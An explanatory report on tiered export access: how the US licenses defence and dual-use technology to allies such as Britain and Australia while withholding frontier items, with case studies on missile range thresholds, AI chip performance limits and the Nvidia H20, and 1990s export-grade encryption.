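# Sharing lesser technology with foreign governments while withholding the most advanced

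## What tiered access means and how export licensing works

Tiered access is a policy under which a government that leads in a technology shares a broad range of it with friendly governments but withholds the most advanced part. A current example is the arms trade under AUKUS, the defence partnership that the United States, Britain and Australia formed in September 2021. Since September 2024, most American military technology can go to approved firms and agencies in Britain and Australia without a licence. Items on a published list, such as classified equipment for operations against satellites, still need one. The US Department of State (2025), in *Exemption for Defense Trade and Cooperation Among Australia, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, checked licence requests for the two countries over three months and estimated that about 18% were for items on the list.

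In this report, the supplier is the government that controls the technology, or a company acting under that government's rules. The partner is the friendly government that wants the technology, together with its firms. Under tiered access, the partner can obtain the lower tier with few licences or none, while the supplier withholds the frontier tier or releases it case by case. This raises the questions of whether a supplier can share broadly and still withhold the frontier, how it enforces the division after the goods, drawings or software have left its hands, and whether withholding achieves anything when the partner can build its own. All three questions depend on export licensing, which governments use to distinguish one transfer from another.

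### Two sets of American rules

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, military equipment and related services on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which deal mainly with civil goods that have military uses.

Under the ITAR, anyone who wants to export a defence article must first get approval from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, unless an exemption applies. This rule appears in *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The EAR, by contrast, cover nearly every item in the United States, including office chairs, but most of those items need no licence for most destinations. According to the Bureau of Industry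 and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item that is "subject to the EAR" needs a licence only if another provision requires one.

A supplier that controls exports under two sets of rules has to change both to give a country wider access. Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026), a law firm's summary of the AUKUS changes, describes how the United States did this for Britain and Australia. Congress required the exemption from the ITAR but did not explicitly require any change to the EAR. BIS changed the EAR separately in April 2024, removing licence requirements for a range of goods bound for the two countries. It estimated that the change would affect more than 1,800 existing licences.

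### From application to decision

The EAR procedure is easier to follow because each step has a deadline. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, officials examine the item, its intended use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS checks that the exporter has classified the item correctly. It then decides the case, asks for more information, returns the application because no licence is needed, or refers it to other departments, mainly Defense, State and Energy.

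Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite a basis in statute and regulation. If a department misses the deadline, it is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees.

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS and referral | 9 | 9 |
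| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time for a department to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time for a department to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time for a department to appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

BIS also has 90 days overall to resolve an application or send it to the President. Cases can take longer. BIS's page about the *Operating Committee (OC)* gives the committee chair's 14 days as an average, and the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while American officials verify the foreign buyer's identity, and while the State Department seeks an assurance from the buyer's government about how it will use the item. If that government prevents the identity check, BIS takes this into account.

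To refuse a license, BIS first sends the applicant a letter of intent to deny. The letter must give BIS's reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and list any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS changes its mind. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. The two sides can negotiate during this process, often over conditions on use.

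An approved licence covers only the item, end use and parties in the application. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice.

### How an exemption differs

When an exporter needs a licence, officials judge that transaction before it happens. For an exemption (the EAR term is "license exception"), they judge a whole class of transactions in advance and write down the conditions, and each exporter decides whether its own shipment meets them. This saves weeks of waiting but moves the risk of a mistake from a government office to a company's compliance staff.

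The State Department refused to narrow the missile entry on the AUKUS excluded list, which sets out the items the exemption does not apply to. Companies had argued that they interpret missile-control terms all the time. The Department answered that an error in a licence application is less risky than the same error by a company clearing its own export. This seems right, but if exporters are to apply a list without supervision, the supplier has to word it so that it leaves little to judgement. Such wording will probably cover some items that an official would have approved on inspection.

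An item on an excluded list can still be exported under an ordinary license, which the supplying government may well grant.

### Consent to re-export

The supplier keeps authority over a defence article after delivering it. The ITAR section *Country of ultimate destination* requires the holder to get written American approval before reselling the article, sending it to another country or putting it to a new use, unless an exemption expressly allows this. A British firm that receives an American component without a licence under the AUKUS exemption still needs authorisation from Washington to send it on to, say, Poland. The State Department applies the same requirement to articles that British or Australian firms make from American technical data received under the exemption.

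The ITAR and the EAR treat foreign products with American parts differently. According to Stony Brook University's guidance for its researchers, *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*, a munitions-list part brings the whole product under the ITAR. The EAR generally don't cover a foreign product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for the few countries under the tightest restrictions, though BIS sets no minimum for certain items, including some encryption technology. A foreign manufacturer that wants to sell freely therefore has a reason to keep American civil parts below a quarter of the value and to leave out American military parts.

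An item made abroad with no American parts can fall under the EAR even if it never enters the United States. Under what BIS calls foreign direct product rules, this can happen when the maker used specified American technology or software, or made the item in a plant that is itself a product of such technology or software. One of these rules covers advanced computing chips.

### Release to a person

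*Deemed exports*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Stony Brook University's staff guidance, *Deemed Exports*, explains that no equipment has to leave the country. A conversation in a laboratory can be enough, or a visit during which a guest sees how a machine works. According to BIS guidelines for licence applicants, the rule does not apply to permanent residents, refugees or others with protected status under immigration law.

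The two rulebooks then differ in how they assign the person to a country. Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The ITAR definition, reproduced by the regulatory site CustomsMobile, counts it as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residence. The Commerce Department therefore treats an engineer who was born Iranian and later became British as British, while the State Department treats the engineer as both Iranian and British. The State Department applies the same test abroad under the "deemed reexport" rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), for example when a firm in Britain shows American technical data to a French employee.

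This complicates any policy that sorts technology by country, because a partner's firms employ people from many countries. The State Department has had to write separate exemptions for employees with two nationalities.

### Four things a supplier can withhold

*Finished hardware* is the simplest to control. Customs officers can stop a radar at the border, and after export the radars can still be counted and located. They also need spare parts. The rules therefore cover the shipment and, later, where the hardware is and who has it.

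*Design and production knowledge* can spread without any further shipment. The partner can copy drawings, and the supplier cannot take back what the partner's engineers have learned. The State Department therefore wants to approve the relationship before the first exchange. *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an American firm that will help a foreign one to submit a proposed agreement, which cannot take effect without written approval. The eCFR's definition of a *Defense service* includes training and assistance with design, manufacture, repair or use. One company asked the State Department about an American firm that advises Australia's defence department using only information the Australians supply. The Department replied that it has an interest in how foreigners use American expertise "even if no technical data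 is transferred".

*Software source code* is the text that programmers write, and object code is the compiled version that a machine runs. Sending either abroad is an export. Inside the United States, showing source code to a foreign national is a deemed export, but handing over object code is not. This is probably because source code shows how a program works and lets the reader change it, much like a design drawing, while object code is closer to a finished product. Because software can be copied for free, BIS also controls the passwords and decryption keys that unlock it. Passing one on, knowing that it will release controlled software, needs the same permission as passing on the software. Published software mostly falls outside the EAR because it is already public.

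*Access to a service* gives the partner only the results of requests sent to the supplier's computers. The supplier can stop the service at any moment, which makes access the easiest form of sharing to withdraw, but export law covers it poorly. The EAR define an export as shipment or transmission out of the country, release of technology or source code, or the transfer of certain spacecraft. Running a program on an American server from abroad is none of these, unless the answer itself contains controlled technology. This gap matters most for AI models that companies offer as remote services, which were the subject of a US directive in June 2026.

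### What suppliers and partners want

Suppliers' official reasons for tiering tend to be supporting allies and promoting sales. The State Department presents the AUKUS exemption as a way to speed up defence trade, help allies cooperate and lighten the burden on exporters. Perkins Coie adds that a central goal of the partnership is to develop each country's industry in fields such as hypersonic weapons, undersea warfare and AI.

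Governments seldom list influence over the buyer as an aim of a trade rule, but the powers they keep suggest that it is one. A supplier that can revoke a licence, refuse a re-export or delay spare parts has bargaining power for as long as the equipment is in service. Tiering also limits leaks, since each new holder of a technology is another possible source for a rival. These aims can conflict, as one exchange over the AUKUS list shows. A commenter objected that an entry on the list would disrupt AUKUS's own projects, but the Department kept the entry, saying that critical technologies still needed case-by-case review.

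Partners mainly want equipment that their own industry could not produce soon or at all. Price also matters, because a medium-sized country that buys from an existing production line shares the development cost with the supplier's own forces, whereas a national programme would spread the whole cost over a small order.

They also want supplies that nobody can cut off and equipment they can use as they see fit. The public comments on the AUKUS rule give some indirect evidence of this, though the Department does not name the commenters and many were probably companies. Three commenters asked for the exemption to cover the three countries' forces when they deploy overseas, and the Department wrote a separate, limited exemption for this. Another proposed that the country holding an item, rather than the country it came from, should authorise its transfer to other allies, but the Department declined.

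A supplier has good reason to require its consent for re-export, because that consent is a large part of its influence. For the partner, the same power is a risk that grows with every system it buys. Under BIS rules on software licence keys, the risk can arise years after the sale. If the United States later restricts a customer, even the key that renews its existing software may need a new export licence.

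## Deciding whether to withhold a technology from a partner

A supplier that refuses a technology to a capable partner usually only delays the partner. The partner can learn to build the item, buy it from another country, or wait until it is so common that nobody can restrict it. The denial period is the time the fastest of these options would take. If a partner would need twelve years to build a certain radar but could buy a similar one elsewhere in three, the denial period is three years.

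Whether the delay is worth having depends on what the supplier gains and loses in each year of it, and on what the refusal costs. A supplier can set this out as a simple calculation, in which the alternative to withholding is to share the technology freely:

Net value of withholding = D × (s − a) − C − q × X

- D is the denial period in years.
- s is the risk the supplier avoids each year, such as leaks to a rival or uses that it opposes.
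- a is the yearly loss from having a weaker ally.
- C is the cost in lost sales and goodwill.
- q is the chance that refusal makes the partner build a rival product and sell it to others.
- X is what that rival product would cost the supplier.

A positive result means withholding is better than sharing. If a is larger than s, the supplier loses more each year from its ally's weakness than it gains in safety, so a longer denial period increases the net loss.

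### An illustration

Suppose that s is 3, a is 1 and X is 20, in any unit of value. If the supplier refuses outright, it loses 4 in sales and goodwill, and there is a 50% chance of a rival product. Selling the partner a less advanced version (the lower tier) cuts that loss to 1 and the chance of a rival product to 10%. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Policy | Denial period of 2 years | Denial period of 15 years |
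|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | 4 − 4 − 10 = −10 | 30 − 4 − 10 = 16 |
| Lower tier, frontier withheld | 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 | 30 − 1 − 2 = 27 |

If the denial period is two years, sharing everything is better for the supplier than refusing outright, but offering a lower tier is slightly better than either. If it is fifteen years, refusing and offering a lower tier are both better than sharing everything. On these numbers, refusal breaks even with full sharing at seven years, and the lower tier does so at eighteen months.

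The lower tier is worth 11 more than refusal in both columns because the example makes a large assumption, that selling the lesser version changes neither the denial period nor the yearly gains and losses. If the partner's engineers learn enough from the sales to shorten a fifteen-year denial period to nine and a half years, the lower tier is worth 16, the same as refusal. In the two-year case, losing six months reduces its value to zero. The sales could also lengthen the denial period, if a partner with something adequate in service never starts its own programme.

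### Which inputs a supplier can estimate

Lost sales are the easiest input to estimate. Air University, the US Air Force's college, describes two ways to assess the economic effects of an arms transfer. Analysts can collect detailed data on the sale or run an economic model, which is faster but less precise. For chips, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that export restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter.

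The longer-term part of C is harder to estimate, because lost revenue might mean less research. Two studies cited there, both from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, disagree on this. According to one, controls can weaken American firms by reducing the revenue that pays for research. The other found no harm to innovation at thirty firms. Goodwill is also hard to estimate because it has no market price.

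The supplier's armed forces can probably estimate a fairly well because they plan operations with the partner. They have much less evidence for estimating s, which depends on leaks that may never happen.

Officials have found D hard to estimate, even for a rival they studied closely. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Western controls on the Soviet bloc, gives the example of Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export controls. In 1978 he estimated that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. It is also unclear how much of the lead came from the controls, since the Soviet economy was bad at absorbing the technology it did obtain.

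Governments also have less and less control over how soon an item becomes commonplace. In 1964 the federal government paid for two-thirds of American research and development, according to War on the Rocks, whereas private money now pays for nearly 90%. A government may therefore be trying to withhold something that a company developed for the civil market. Software can spread even faster. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that the United States had largely dismantled its controls on strong encryption by 2000.

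The remaining terms, q and X, are mostly guesses. The value of q depends on whether the partner decides to build its own product, a political decision that a future government may make. X depends on who would buy that product. A rival product can take the supplier's customers even if it is not as good. For example, USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, described most Chinese weapons as inferior to the best Western ones but good enough for many buyers, and much cheaper.

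Unfortunately, the guesses matter a great deal. In the illustration, raising D from two years to five, the range of Mountain's estimate, changes the value of refusal from −10 to −4 and that of the lower tier from 1 to 7, so neither changes sign. But if q under the lower tier is 20% instead of 10%, the lower tier's two-year value falls from 1 to −1. No supplier can estimate a partner's future politics to within ten percentage points. So when the denial period is short, the calculation is stronger evidence against outright refusal than for a lower tier.

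### How long a partner needs to build its own

The most detailed argument that D is long for advanced weapons is in Gilli and Gilli (2019), *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They argue that weapons have become too complex for a country that starts late to copy the leader cheaply. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that this was possible, and Gilli and Gilli argue that it was around 1900. Weapons with more parts have more ways for those parts to interfere with one another. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million.

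According to Gilli and Gilli, this complexity means that an imitator needs "absorptive capacity", the laboratories, test ranges, machine tools and trained people without which foreign designs are useless. For example, Soviet spies obtained information on how to make the US Navy's quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

An imitator also needs tacit knowledge, which engineers gain from experience and cannot fully write down. Even the country that invented a technology can lose this knowledge. When the United States tried to remake a material for its nuclear warheads, few records of the process survived and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Remaking the material took ten years and more than $90 million.

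To test the argument, Gilli and Gilli compared two rising powers. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although its shipbuilding industry was weaker and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and had far more help than Germany. Hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and China obtained an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. China also spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. Yet its J-20 entered service only in 2017, with underpowered engines, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the American F-22, which had been operational since 2005. According to the journal's summary of their paper, imitation no longer saves time or money.

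Both cases are about rivals, but the article also mentions Japan, an ally that was rich, led the world in much high technology, and had worked with the United States on weapons production for decades. Japan's F-2 fighter, developed from the American F-16C, was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much to produce. A friendly partner with good access can therefore also find it slow and expensive to build its own weapons.

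The article drew several replies. It had quoted Michael Horowitz as an example of the older view that specific technologies are not hard to copy, and *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the argument in the same journal. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said political scientists' most common objection was that a country with enough political will finds a way to imitate. He answered that some production skills take many years to learn however much a government wants them, and added that imitation had become much harder but was not impossible.

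Another objection is that the partner may not need a copy. In the same interview, Gady pointed out that an anti-ship missile costs from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to a little over a million, while the aircraft carrier it threatens costs over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli called the objection valid but noted that China was building carriers as well as missiles. For a supplier, this means D ends when the partner has something that meets its need, possibly years before it has an equivalent of the withheld item.

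Events since 2019 also suggest the delay can shrink. RUSI's *Large, Crewed Sixth-Generation Aircraft Have Unique Value in the Indo-Pacific* describes how a Chinese manufacturer flew a large next-generation combat aircraft in daylight in December 2024. American officials had disclosed their own demonstrator for such an aircraft in 2020. A former Australian intelligence analyst writing for the Lowy Institute (2025) says observers have generally underestimated the pace of China's military modernisation.

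A test flight reveals little about engines or software, where Gilli and Gilli found the J-20 weakest, so it does not refute their findings. But it fits their account of absorptive capacity. A country that spends twenty years on its first stealth fighter ends up with the laboratories and engineers it lacked at the start, and its next aircraft should take less time. A supplier should probably not assume that it can achieve the same delay again.

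### Whether a lower tier discourages the partner from building

Withholding a technology may encourage a partner to build its own. Levine, Mouzakis and Smith (2000), in *Arms export controls and emerging domestic producers*, point out that an embargo raises the effective price of imports and so makes domestic production more attractive. They modelled the arms market under free trade, controls set by each exporter separately, and a cartel of exporters, and found that the possibility of domestic production significantly changed the results in all three cases.

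The argument for sharing a lesser version is that it weakens the partner's case for developing its own. If the partner can buy a reasonably good product next year, only the remaining difference in quality can justify a national programme, and many finance ministries will not pay for that.

Australia's experience gives some support to this. The United States refused to supply it with the electronic equipment that protects fighters against enemy missiles and radars. Australia then spent many years developing a substitute, with some success, according to Hall and Wylie's *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology* (2010). The United States eventually granted access, and in 2009 Australia abandoned its work on such equipment for fast jets.

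The programme seems to have started because of the refusal and ended because access was granted, though Hall and Wylie say that cause and effect are still debated. They also suggest that a home-grown programme can put pressure on a supplier in a way other actions cannot. If so, a partner might start one in the hope of being offered the original. Offering a lesser version would not remove that motive, because the partner would still lack the most advanced one.

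Hall and Wylie also criticise the economic models for using research spending as a stand-in for innovation, which hides how arduous and uncertain the process is. That uncertainty affects q, which combines the chance that the partner tries to build a rival product with the chance that it succeeds. Refusal makes the attempt more likely. Evidence from Gilli and Gilli suggests that an attempt to build a stealth fighter is unlikely to succeed for a long time, so the supplier can refuse with less fear of a competitor. An attempt to build a small drone or a piece of software is more likely to succeed, so the supplier has more reason to offer a lower tier.

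The opposing argument is that selling lesser technology helps the buyer become a competitor. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) found that China's armed forces put most of their technical effort into using inventions from elsewhere, which they obtained partly by buying foreign systems, alongside theft and reverse engineering. Japan did much the same with British warships a century earlier. According to Gilli and Gilli, the Japanese navy still relied mostly on British-built ships in 1905. It bought particular foreign models, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1912–13 it had ordered into service two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

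Robert Farley made a related criticism in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), writing that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, which increasingly includes the legitimate sale of advanced weapons technology along with the weapons. Gilli and Gilli replied in the two-part *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), stressing that China still lagged in aircraft engines and software as well as stealth.

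Farley's point is more serious for tiered access than for espionage. Gilli and Gilli argue that tacit knowledge passes best face to face, between people who have worked on the system. An ally's engineers have that contact every day when they help build an aircraft under licence, while a spy rarely does.

The two arguments can both be right, because they apply to different kinds of supply. Finished equipment gives the partner's forces what they need but teaches its industry comparatively little. Licensed production teaches it much more, as China's experience with the Russian Su-27 fighter shows. China assembled the aircraft under licence, with Russian experts training its engineers, then broke the agreement in 2004 so that it could make its own version. The copy was still poor. At one point its engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 for the original.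 Licensed production also pays for the partner's factories, which will need further work when the order is complete.

A supplier that wants to discourage a rival industry should therefore prefer to sell finished goods or access to a service rather than share production work. This is difficult when the partner cooperates mainly to develop its own industry, as is partly the case in AUKUS.

### Other suppliers must also refuse

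All of this assumes that the partner cannot buy the item from someone else. When a comparable product is on sale elsewhere, which officials call foreign availability, refusal denies the partner nothing. The supplier still incurs C and loses the sale to a competitor.

The closest thing to a joint refusal was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949. CoCom had no treaty, but its members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned technologies. Some members broke the rules even though they shared an enemy and had little trade with it to lose.

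In 1987 American analysts discovered unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines that Soviet industry could not make. These two sales had removed the obstacle that Gilli and Gilli describe. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that CoCom's lists kept growing, which made them harder to enforce and gave members more reason to defect.

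CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participating countries and a common control list, but each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale. The arrangement therefore does little to stop members from selling to a rival of the United States, and even less to stop them from selling to a friendly country. France or South Korea, for example, would have little reason to refuse a sale to a democracy that could pay just because the United States had refused. The United States can press other suppliers, and it has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop their firms from servicing chipmaking machines at Chinese plants. But imposing its controls on allied firms during the Cold War caused political crises in its alliances.

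A gentler method is to reward cooperation. The Heritage Foundation (2026) proposes that the United States grant allies different levels of exemption from its export controls, depending partly on how closely their own controls match American ones. A partner would then receive less advanced technology in return for helping to withhold the most advanced technology from others. The proposal would appeal to a country that gains more from American technology than it would from selling its own, but much less to one with a large arms industry.

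New sellers are making it harder for suppliers to jointly refuse to sell ordinary weapons. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, notes that newer arms producers now supplement or even replace established ones in parts of the market, citing Türkiye's Bayraktar drones. A supplier should therefore work out the denial period for each item. Where several countries sell something similar, that period is close to zero and the item belongs in the lower tier. Joint refusal is practical mainly where there are only two or three suppliers and all of them see the same danger.

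### The partner must believe that supply will last

A partner that gives up its own programme loses its engineers and factories, and needs years to replace them. It will give up the programme only if it expects the supplier to keep delivering for the life of the equipment, including spare parts and updates. Assurances from the supplier's current government are weak evidence of what its next government will do.

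Supply can also fail for reasons unrelated to policy. The Washington Institute reports that American stockpile shortages during the war in Ukraine led other customers to reconsider their plans. Dependence on a single source, whether the United States or Russia, had become a liability, and countries began to consider domestic production or other suppliers. The United States had not refused these customers anything, but they could see that it might have little to spare in a long war.

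Current American policy may add to the doubt. An executive order of February 2026 promotes arms sales to strengthen American industry and encourages allies to invest more in their own defence capabilities, according to *Implications of Trump's Arms Sales Strategy* (2026) from IGCC, a University of California institute. Allies could do this by buying more American equipment, but some will take it as a reason to build their own. IGCC expects the strategy's rationale to endure but warns that political uncertainty may complicate it.

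A supplier can make its promise more believable by making it harder to break. An exemption that a legislature requires is more durable than one that an agency can withdraw, and a stock of spare parts held in the partner's country reassures the partner more than a delivery schedule. With each of these steps, the supplier also gives up some of the influence it gets from being able to cut the partner off.

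If the partner does not trust the supply, offering the lesser version loses most of its advantage over outright refusal. In the two-year illustration, if the partner buys the lesser version but still has a 50% chance of producing a rival product, the result falls from 1 to −7, close to the −10 of refusal.

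## Drawing the line between what is shared and what is withheld

Governments and companies have mostly used four methods to separate the lower tier from the frontier tier: a performance threshold, a deliberately weakened export version, an older generation released after a delay, and a single product with some functions switched off. Lists of excluded items, such as the one under AUKUS, often combine several of these methods. Each method has a typical weakness, which buyers and sellers tend to find within a few years.

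### The missile threshold

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among supplier countries. The G7 governments announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Members almost always refuse to export complete rockets or drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg, and 300 km is roughly the range a country would need in a regional war. Members decide case by case on systems that have the range but carry less.

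The trouble is that a missile has no single range. With a lighter warhead, the same engine reaches a higher speed and the missile flies farther. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine burns, the final speed v and the range R are approximately:

v = u × ln[(S + F + P) / (S + P)]

R = v² / g

Here u is the exhaust speed, S the weight of the empty missile, F the weight of the fuel, P the weight of the payload and g the acceleration of gravity. Suppose a missile weighs 1,200 kg empty, carries 2,100 kg of fuel and has an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. It flies about 278 km with an 800 kg warhead, which appears to be below the line, but about 349 km with a 500 kg warhead. The seller could truthfully advertise a 280 km missile and still be selling one that the regime is meant to stop.

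A missile can fly farther with a lighter payload, so under the MTCR's rules members should take this trade-off into account and judge a system by its maximum capability. But a buyer can also alter a missile after delivery. The Soviet Scud-B carried about a tonne for 300 km. Iraqi engineers roughly halved the weight of the warhead and added fuel, and in 1988 Iraq fired the modified missiles at Tehran, which the original could not have reached from Iraq.

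Products also tend to cluster just below published limits. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a stated range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia initially gave their BrahMos cruise missile a range of 290 km. India joined the MTCR in 2016 and tested a longer-range BrahMos the following year, so the MTCR limit probably constrained the original range more than engineering did.

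A threshold can also cover systems its drafters did not have in mind. Large surveillance drones exceed the 500 kg payload and 300 km range limits, although they fly slowly and would be a poor choice for delivering a nuclear warhead. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km/h as part of the less restricted category. It in effect added speed as a third criterion, because payload and range no longer separated the systems it wanted to withhold from those it wanted to sell.

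### Measuring an AI chip

The American threshold for AI chips combines two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out how to calculate them:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

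MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. Each step counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets, so the first two terms multiplied together usually equal the speed listed there. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can often process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from gaining or losing by its choice of format. If the results differ between formats, the highest one counts.

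Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, the figure in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Its die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, measures 814 square millimetres. Dividing TPP by that area gives a performance density of about 19.

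| Control entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, most restricted | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, most restricted | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less restricted | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, less restricted | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip needs to meet only one row. The H100's score is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Density matters for smaller chips because, without a density test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several that each stayed under 4,800, and the buyer could reconnect them.

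BIS published these figures in February 2025. A November 2026 rule changed many of the related conditions, including which countries need a licence, but neither Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) nor Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a change to the performance figures.

Part of the test depends on how a chip is marketed as well as on its TPP. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres falls outside both entries if its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, and the company made a version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

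### The H20, a chip made to fit under the line

Nvidia's data-centre chips for China show how quickly a manufacturer can redesign around a threshold. The American rule of October 2022 applied to chips that combined high processing power with links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links, kept the processing power and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS dropped link speed from the test and adopted performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reported. It also created a "gray zone" of weaker chips whose exporters had to notify it before shipping, so that officials would at least see what was being sold near the threshold.

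Nvidia then produced the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. The less restricted entry starts at 2,400 for a chip of its density (about 2.9), so the H20 fell outside both entries by 32 points, or just over 1%.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP. That is a fair guide to how the chips compare for training a large AI model, which consists mainly of arithmetic, and a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100. TPP is a poorer guide to running a finished model because it doesn't measure how fast a chip reads from memory. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word or part of a word, and when it serves one user at a time, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

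Take a model that occupies 70 gigabytes. If the chip must read all of it for each unit of text, or token, its memory bandwidth divided by 70 gives the most tokens it can produce in a second:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Upper limit (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 69 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 |

On this measure the weakened chip is about a fifth faster than the H100. The advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then read each parameter once for all of them, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit again. The table also shows that the H200 and H100 have the same TPP, although the H200 has over 40% more memory bandwidth.

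In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*. The controls cover memory chips that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. But they exempt memory packaged with a processor if processing is the main function, and the H20's memory is packaged this way.

The US government closed the gap in April 2025 with a letter to Nvidia requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20 and of any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia was left with stock it could no longer sell and took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. Chinese regulators, who by then had their own doubts about the chip, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in it and discouraged companies from buying it.

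So the H20 had two weaknesses as a lower-tier chip. It was stronger in the fastest-growing use than its official score indicated, and the buyer's government knew that the supplier had made it second-rate on purpose. A weakened version can keep a partner from building its own only if the partner is willing to buy it. The Soviet Union had a similar reputation problem with its T-72 tank, because the export models had poorer armour and ammunition than the ones it kept for itself. When American forces destroyed Iraq's T-72s in 1991, many buyers judged Soviet tanks in general by the result.

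### Export-grade encryption

Chips work independently, so a weak chip abroad doesn't affect a strong one at home. Encryption is different because two parties must use the same method to communicate. In the 1990s the United States had a weaker tier of encryption for foreigners, and that tier was still putting Americans at risk fifteen years after the policy ended.

An encryption key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Under a 1992 arrangement, American companies could get quick approval to export software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. That was a lot for a private attacker but manageable for an intelligence agency. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit edition in the United States and a 40-bit edition everywhere else. The rules also limited exported software to RSA keys of at most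 512 bits. RSA keys are the much longer kind that a browser and a website use to agree on a secret when they connect.

Researchers showed that the 40-bit keys allowed in exported products could be broken. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from Netscape's international edition in eight days, using computers at his institute and two universities. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours. Meanwhile, foreign companies were free to sell stronger products, so American firms were losing customers. The government relaxed the limits in stages, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single review.

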